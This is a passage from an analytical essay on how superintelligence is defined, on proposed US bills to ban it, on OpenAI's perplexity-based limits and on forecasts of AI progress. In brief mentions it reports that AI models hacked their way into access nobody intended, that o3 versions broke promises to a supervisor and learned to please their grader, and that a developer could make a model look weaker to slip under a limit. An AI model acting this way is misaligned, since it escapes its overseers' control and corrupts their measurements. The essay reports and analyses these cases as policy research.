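Nobody could carry out this comparison, though, because it would mean taking thousands of experts away from modern computers for a decade, once for each task. The achievements of real research fields between 2010 and 2020 could serve as a substitute, but those fields were not well coordinated and rarely worked on one problem. The definition is intended only to convey how capable a superintelligent machine would be, and a regulator couldn't use it as a test.

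Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. Chess engines are already close to this, since a grandmaster's advice rarely improves their moves. They rejected the definition, first because the bar could be extremely high. If AI greatly amplifies what people can do, people might keep contributing something until machines were far beyond the other threshold. Second, the name suggests that people would no longer be needed, but they would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

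### What a superintelligence still couldn't do

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence:

- **Physics:** signals can't travel faster than light, and computation uses energy.
- **Real time:** some experiments take as long as they take.
- **Physical manipulation:** building things needs time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
- **Ignorance:** measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits prediction and control.
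- **Complexity:** some problems need more computation than any computer could do.
- **Logic:** no program can answer certain questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Some of these limits are a long way off. At room temperature, the laws of physics require at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit of information. A machine using 20 watts, roughly as much as a brain, could therefore erase up to 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Bostrom's 1998 estimate for the brain was about 10^17 operations a second, so machines far more powerful than we are seem physically possible, even if each operation erases many bits.

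The limit of real time would matter much sooner. Even a superintelligence might have to wait years to find out whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives, unless it could simulate the human body accurately enough to skip the trial. The limits from complexity may matter less than they appear to, because they usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, and approximate answers are often good enough in practice.

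Genewein and colleagues admit that the list doesn't establish whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole brain or restore the climate. Bostrom's calculation of the best time to launch a superintelligence depends heavily on a cure for ageing.

### Company slogans and a president's preference

Companies use the word more loosely. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and said that within ten years AI might do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This is at least a rough threshold, close to DeepMind's.

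In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, does not say how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent. He promises everyone an AI that helps them reach their own goals, make things and be a better friend, and contrasts this with companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. His letter is about who should benefit from AI. A very good assistant could do everything he describes without surpassing the best people at anything.

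Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He means very advanced AI that always serves people, works within limits and often specialises in one area, such as medicine. Unlike Bostrom's definition, which requires generality and leaves out goals, Suleyman's includes good goals and requires little generality. DeepMind's scale would class a superhuman medical system as narrow, alongside AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Calling a system humanist doesn't ensure that it will serve people, and Suleyman concedes that nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that such a system is safe.

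In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This usage broadens the term further to include the AI already on people's phones, and would make a ban on superintelligence a ban on AI.

### Intelligence or power

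Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the debate should focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence, which is only one source of it. Our brains are much like those of people ten thousand years ago, but we are vastly more powerful because we have better tools, more knowledge and larger organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be another such tool.

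It follows that people can limit a system's power without limiting its intelligence. A brilliant program with no access to money, factories or the internet can't do much. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour audits, monitoring and restrictions on access. They expect organisations to take decades to reorganise around AI, as factories did with electricity.

They also doubt that there is much room to exceed human ability at some of the tasks that matter most. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting elections falls at some unknown point between chess, which leaves a great deal of room above the best human players, and guessing fair coin tosses, which no intellect can get right more than half the time on average.

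Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They point out that people have adopted AI quickly even for serious work. Doctors, for example, consulted chatbots long before their hospitals had a policy on it. They also see no reason why human ability should be close to the limit of what is possible.

The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, and a definition based only on mental performance leaves out what a system could do to us. But intelligence can lead to power. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the models used their hacking skills to gain access nobody had meant to give them. Companies also give capable systems more access because access makes them more useful.

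Falling prices could also change society a great deal without any superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. A job that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. They compare the resulting social change to industrialisation and expect it even if the best models stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, since they use similar examples themselves. They later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with their opponents, and both sides agreed there that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it were deployed in the near future. Much of their remaining dispute is about whether such a system will be deployed soon.

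### Where the best models of late 2026 stand

In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. The best score at launch was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

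Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against the employee standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

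Models are far better at mathematics problems than at Epoch's office tasks, which isn't surprising, because a mathematics problem has a definite answer and somebody has already decided that it is worth solving. Much of the difficulty in the office tasks is deciding what to look for and noticing when a first attempt isn't good enough.

These models are nowhere near superintelligence by DeepMind's 2026 definition. Genewein and colleagues list some remarkable achievements, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But the definition requires a system to reliably beat ten thousand experts at virtually everything, and these models can't replace one employee on a research task.

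The models also fall short of Level 5 on the 2023 scale, because Epoch's employees still beat them. It is harder to say whether they have reached Level 2. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said GPT-6 Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Epoch's test doesn't refute this, since the tasks all came from one organisation, and a selective employer may well expect work that half of skilled adults couldn't deliver. But the test does make the claim less obvious than it would seem from the mathematics scores.

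These models come closest to qualifying as superintelligent under Bostrom's 2014 definition, if "humans" means ordinary people. Most people would do much worse than the models on Epoch's tasks, so the models' failure to match Epoch's staff is only weak evidence against them here. The models far exceed an ordinary person in mathematics, programming and the number of languages they know. They still have weaknesses that hardly any person has, such as the poor long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues measured in GPT-5 in 2025, and the phrase "virtually all domains" allows few such weaknesses. A lawyer could still make a respectable case that such a system qualifies, which matters if the definition is in a criminal statute.

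### The first bill and the 2025 Statement

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to *S. 2938*, Legisletter's guide to the bill. The department would also have to plan how to prevent or manage superintelligence, with nationalisation as one option.

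The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains, and modify itself. The second trait alone would describe AGI, since a system that only matches people would have it. The other two narrow the definition by how a system operates rather than how intelligent it is. A mildly superhuman agent that could rewrite its own code would fit, while a far more intelligent system that only answered questions might not. Because the bill calls for testing systems rather than banning them outright, a loose definition does less harm than it would in a ban.

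A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

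The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is roughly Level 5 plus a margin, so the ban would not cover today's models. The first condition for ending the ban, scientific agreement, resembles Yampolskiy's demand for proof that people can control a superintelligence, but agreement is easier to reach than proof, so the ban could end. The Statement gives no way to measure either condition. That is acceptable in a public appeal, but a law would need somebody to decide when the conditions had been met.

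### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026. Axios describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for one. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is an AGI, arguably a fairly modest one, so the summary in effect describes a ban on AGI.

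The bill they introduced on 23 September, now S. 5493, seems narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also uses the word "exceeds". A machine that only matched human performance would no longer meet this part of the definition.

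That is a small improvement. A system slightly better than people at slightly more than half of all tasks would still qualify, though it would be far below both Level 5 and DeepMind's threshold. The choice of which humans to compare against also matters more than the change from "match" to "exceed". A prosecutor could argue that current models already exceed the average person in most domains, but they clearly don't exceed the best specialists.

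The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It is based on power rather than general intelligence, so Narayanan and Kapoor might find it the more sensible of the two. A system that was superhuman only at designing viruses might meet it if it could also get them made and released. The definition would be very hard to apply, since nobody can safely check whether a system could overthrow a government.

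The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. The bill defines advanced AI as systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of Hawley's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the pause would apply to new models trained with as much computation as GPT-4. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

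### The six precursor traits

The part of the bill with the most immediate effect may be its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the capacity to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
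- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. The sponsors said in their announcement that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It is debatable whether current models accelerate research "greatly", but the bill also covers systems that simply automate it.

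The trait of deceiving people may be even broader. The versions of o3 that broke their promises to a supervisor might have it, and so might any chatbot that can write a convincing character in a novel, because it can also write a convincing lie. A court might read the trait more narrowly, perhaps requiring a kind of deception that could lead to superintelligence, but developers who could face prison would not want to rely on that.

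Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that it bans systems for what they could do instead of what they have done. The objection about recklessness is serious because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They could break the law without knowing that the model would have a banned trait, and a court would have to decide how much they should have foreseen. The other objection is weaker because governments routinely ban possession of things that could do great harm, such as nerve gas.

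Sanders told reporters that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar says no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. He says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

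Some people who share the sponsors' worry don't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserve credit but that a "more measured approach" is necessary. Others object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would start immediately.

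Sanders and Casar could reply to Schlangen that they do intend to stop today's most dangerous systems. That position would be coherent, and the evidence of hacking by current models gives it some support. But the bill's title would then describe only part of what it bans. The bill doesn't let people support a ban on machines that far surpass us while keeping models that speed up research.

The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support it. S. 5493 uses that term once without defining it, so the shorter bill would need a definition. Yampolskiy's classes show how difficult it would be to write one, since developers who use AI tools to build better AI are already doing a limited version of recursive self-improvement.

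### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Brockman and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a different kind of limit, under which AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The companies would revise the limits over time, and nobody could pass one without first showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

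This avoids having to define superintelligence at all. A series of limits needs only a scale, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the *n* tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

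perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the passage has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. The pretraining loss that developers track is the logarithm of the perplexity.

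Perplexity is a useful measure because it changes smoothly and a company can calculate it with little compute before releasing a model. It also remains informative when a test such as FrontierMath no longer is because models get nearly every question right.

However, perplexity is a strange measure of how far AI exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people predict text worse than even a small version of GPT-3, so by this measure AI passed people years ago. Yet GPT-3, a model from 2020, is not generally considered superhuman. The companies would therefore have to decide what level of ability each perplexity represents, which raises the same questions about tasks and people that the scale was meant to avoid.

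They would also have to agree on the text and how to divide it. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token solves this particular problem.

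Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes a model capable. A model's usefulness also depends on later training, its tools and how long it can think about a problem. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

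Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to manipulate. Companies usually want a low perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to report a high one. A developer could make a model slightly worse at predicting unimportant words, which would raise its perplexity without reducing its ability to write programs or plan an attack. An outside inspector with access to the model might catch this, but Altman and Brockman's proposal would need inspectors to have extensive access.

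Kaplan's other objection is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable this way. The objection seems the most serious of the three, because better inspection wouldn't remove the incentive. Højmark and colleagues also saw o3 become more concerned with pleasing its grader during this kind of training.

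## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Bans and limits on superintelligence are urgent only if it could arrive fairly soon. Nobody can yet check forecasts of superintelligence itself, but AI researchers have also predicted many smaller achievements, some of which have now happened.

### The 2023 task forecasts

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 39 tasks as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories would need less than a year to get a machine to do it, even if the laboratory chose not to try. The table compares eight of the forecasts with events up to early December 2026.

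| Task | When the forecast reached 50% | Done by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | By 2033 | Yes |
| Play an unfamiliar computer game as well as a beginner within ten minutes | By 2033 | Apparently not |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | By 2033 | Not yet |
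| Install the wiring in a new house | Between 2033 and 2047 | Not yet |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference | Between 2033 and 2047 | Unclear |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems that top journals would publish | Between 2033 and 2047 | Partly |
| Solve a famous, long-unsolved problem in mathematics | After 2047 | Yes |

The researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 it solved one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours, and in November it helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The combined forecast had put such a result more than twenty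 years later.

Two of the other "yes" answers follow from AI's success at harder tasks. Putnam problems have known answers, so they should be easy for a system that can settle a Millennium Prize problem. Building a payment website is a much smaller job than translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language, which AI did in under two weeks.

The theorem task is only partly done because the machine must also think up the theorems. Patel says AI has produced hundreds of important results, but he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions. The machine learning study is hard to score because the survey allows no human help after a one-sentence description. AI agents now do a lot of such work, but people still often step in.

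AI has not mastered the physical tasks earlier than forecast. In November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which implies that they don't yet. But if he is right, the task may already be feasible in the survey's sense, since a laboratory could manage it within a year. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, writes that a key difference between people and current AI is how quickly people master new computer games.

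The unfinished tasks don't show that the forecasters were wrong, because a 50% chance by 2033 leaves seven more years. Their clearest mistake was expecting machines to wire a house before solving a famous mathematical problem. Moravec had warned in the 1980s that adult reasoning is easier to give machines than the perception and movement of a small child.

The researchers' forecasts had also been moving in the wrong direction. Grace and colleagues had asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, and the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. Between 2022 and 2023, the task forecasts moved earlier by only one year on average, while the forecast for HLMI moved earlier by thirteen. Respondents apparently changed their minds much more about AI in general than about what it would be able to do next.

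Eight tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the three in mathematics probably came early for a shared reason. The results suggest that the researchers greatly underestimated progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they don't show that the date for HLMI is too late by the same amount.

### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

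- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This test is easier than HLMI in most respects, because the system doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a person. Yet the experts' median forecast is 2050, three years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

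Both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. LEAP first asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80% in both groups. If so, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance of AGI reaches 50% only in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

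The event is also a vote, which could come some years after the technology. The wording isn't quite settled either, because a footnote in LEAP's report describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, but not when superintelligence would arrive. Experts gave an 11% chance that AI would reach the highest level on the scale, comparable in importance to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

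### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

The panel's easiest forecast to check concerned the 80% time horizon, a measurement by the AI evaluators at METR that *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time people took. The 80% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 80%. It measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works.

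When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had risen nearly as much as the experts expected it to rise in eight months.

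The experts' longer forecast was stranger, because it implies a sharp slowdown after 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so their forecast for December works out to one doubling every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert gave 2030, which would require each doubling after 2026 to take more than two years. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 requires a much smaller slowdown. The experts may have had good reasons to expect AI to slow down, or they may simply have given cautious answers to any question about a distant year.

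Even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do a normal day's work in any job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can usually score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR also takes its human times from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who knows the project. It warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

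### Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development

Some forecasters model AI research instead of collecting opinions. They estimate how much work remains and how much faster AI will make it. The forecast depends mainly on whether the speed keeps rising. Suppose superintelligence is eight years away at the old pace, and AI has just doubled that pace. If the speed never rises again, the work takes four years. If it doubles again after each two years' worth of work at the old pace, the four stages take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, less than two years in all.

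The best-known of these forecasts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company uses each AI system to help build the next. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task as well as the best engineer but faster and more cheaply. Even then, progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because experiments still need time and computing power. By September it is about fifty times as fast, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

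One calculation behind the scenario extrapolates METR's time horizon. In its faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, the third takes about four, and infinitely many fit into 50 months. The horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one day. This is a serious weakness, because the assumption about doublings sets the latest possible date almost regardless of how capable today's systems are.

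The project's forecasts have changed more than once. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had already moved his median to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. In December 2025 the project published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than before, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less until then. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from late November, Kokotajlo says the full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Revising a forecast as evidence arrives is sensible, but moves of several years in each direction show how sensitive the method is to the assumption about how much AI speeds up research.

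### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR has tried to measure that number. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

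Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithms, while METR's applies to capabilities overall, so they can't be compared directly. The scenario attributes about half of normal progress to algorithms and half to computing power. If progress from computing power has kept its old pace, algorithms must be improving three times as fast as normal for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). *AI 2027* reaches that figure in January 2027, so Mowshowitz's claim seems about right if METR's estimate is correct.

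METR's estimate is very uncertain, however, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 4.8 for algorithms. The low end would put Anthropic well behind the scenario, and the high end ahead of the scenario's level for March 2027. When METR includes models from other companies, its overall figure falls to 1.4.

Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

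In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, and the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-off gain from training models to reason, only later.

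This fits both METR's lower figure for all companies together and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree mostly about what has kept the pace high since. This matters a great deal for forecasts, because a gain from AI assistance would probably grow as the models improve, while a one-off gain wouldn't.

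### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published more direct evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the success rates of OpenAI's research agents generally rose between January and July across several levels of task difficulty. Researchers also used the agents much more. Patel says the heaviest tenth of users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

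Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI also still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Even a few of these remaining human jobs would hold back progress out of proportion to their number. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times as fast. If agents did 90% of the work, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times.

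The amount of work that agents do is a poor guide to how much they speed up research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports 3.1 days of agent work for each human working day, but points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power.

### The sudden improvement in pretraining loss

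A faster fall in perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI has suggested as a basis for limits, is another sign of acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast underestimated progress in algorithms, now works at METR. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year.

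The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years before solving its problems and releasing two years of ordinary human research at once. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, OpenAI's progress should slow again once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power, whereas the rapid improvement should continue if AI is doing more and more of the research.

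Perplexity also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR note of 5 December, reports that two broader indexes of capability don't show the same sudden change. To explain the discrepancy, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use longer answers. For now, the loss figures are good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but weak evidence that AI in general is improving seven times as fast.

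### What each forecaster is dating

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. But in November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls the second event superintelligence, although that level of ability only arguably qualifies, and DeepMind's definition requires far more.

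Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. Patel's introduction to the November debate puts Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Erdil himself says 10–20% over three years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's forecast, which is even more alarming than Patel's. The table shows how much the events differ.

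| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research is fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
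| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they concern different events. Erdil's 2040 is for full automation, which presumably includes physical work, while Patel's 2030 is for an event that doesn't require it. Erdil can also give 20% to an explosion before 2029 and 50% to full automation by 2040 without contradicting himself. The choice of event can make a much larger difference, as in the 2023 survey, where the forecasts for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart.

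Most of the gap between Patel and the LEAP experts is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Patel's standard, the best expert in every field, is harder to meet than LEAP's 90th percentile, so the difference in standards can't explain why his date is twenty years earlier. The need for a vote and the limit on cost might account for a few of those years. The panel also answered in the spring, before the results in mathematics that impressed Patel. He moved his date by several years in about three months, so some of the experts may have moved theirs too.

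Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are the easiest to compare because they give probabilities for the same event by the same date. A 20% chance means odds of one to four and a 50% chance means even odds, so Kokotajlo puts the odds of the explosion at least four times as high as Erdil does. Neither considers the difference enormous, and both think even the lower probability calls for a serious plan.

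### The disagreement about bottlenecks

Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo mainly over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, better AIs find ways to get more out of a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of data, and those gains help them find still more. The loop has to continue through many orders of magnitude to produce an explosion, perhaps with ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that the loop would continue that long.

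The doubling of pace that METR reported doesn't settle this, because computing power was still growing at the time. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which favours Kokotajlo's side. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so others can't judge how strong that finding is.

Patel compares AI research with mathematics. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check its answers, and he thinks this kind of checking is possible in AI research too. A laboratory can test whether a new training method lowers the loss without a theory of why it works. His critic Cindy Wu replies that the hard part is choosing what to measure, since a system can improve its score without becoming more capable. Patel suggests several measures that would be hard to cheat, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether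 an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

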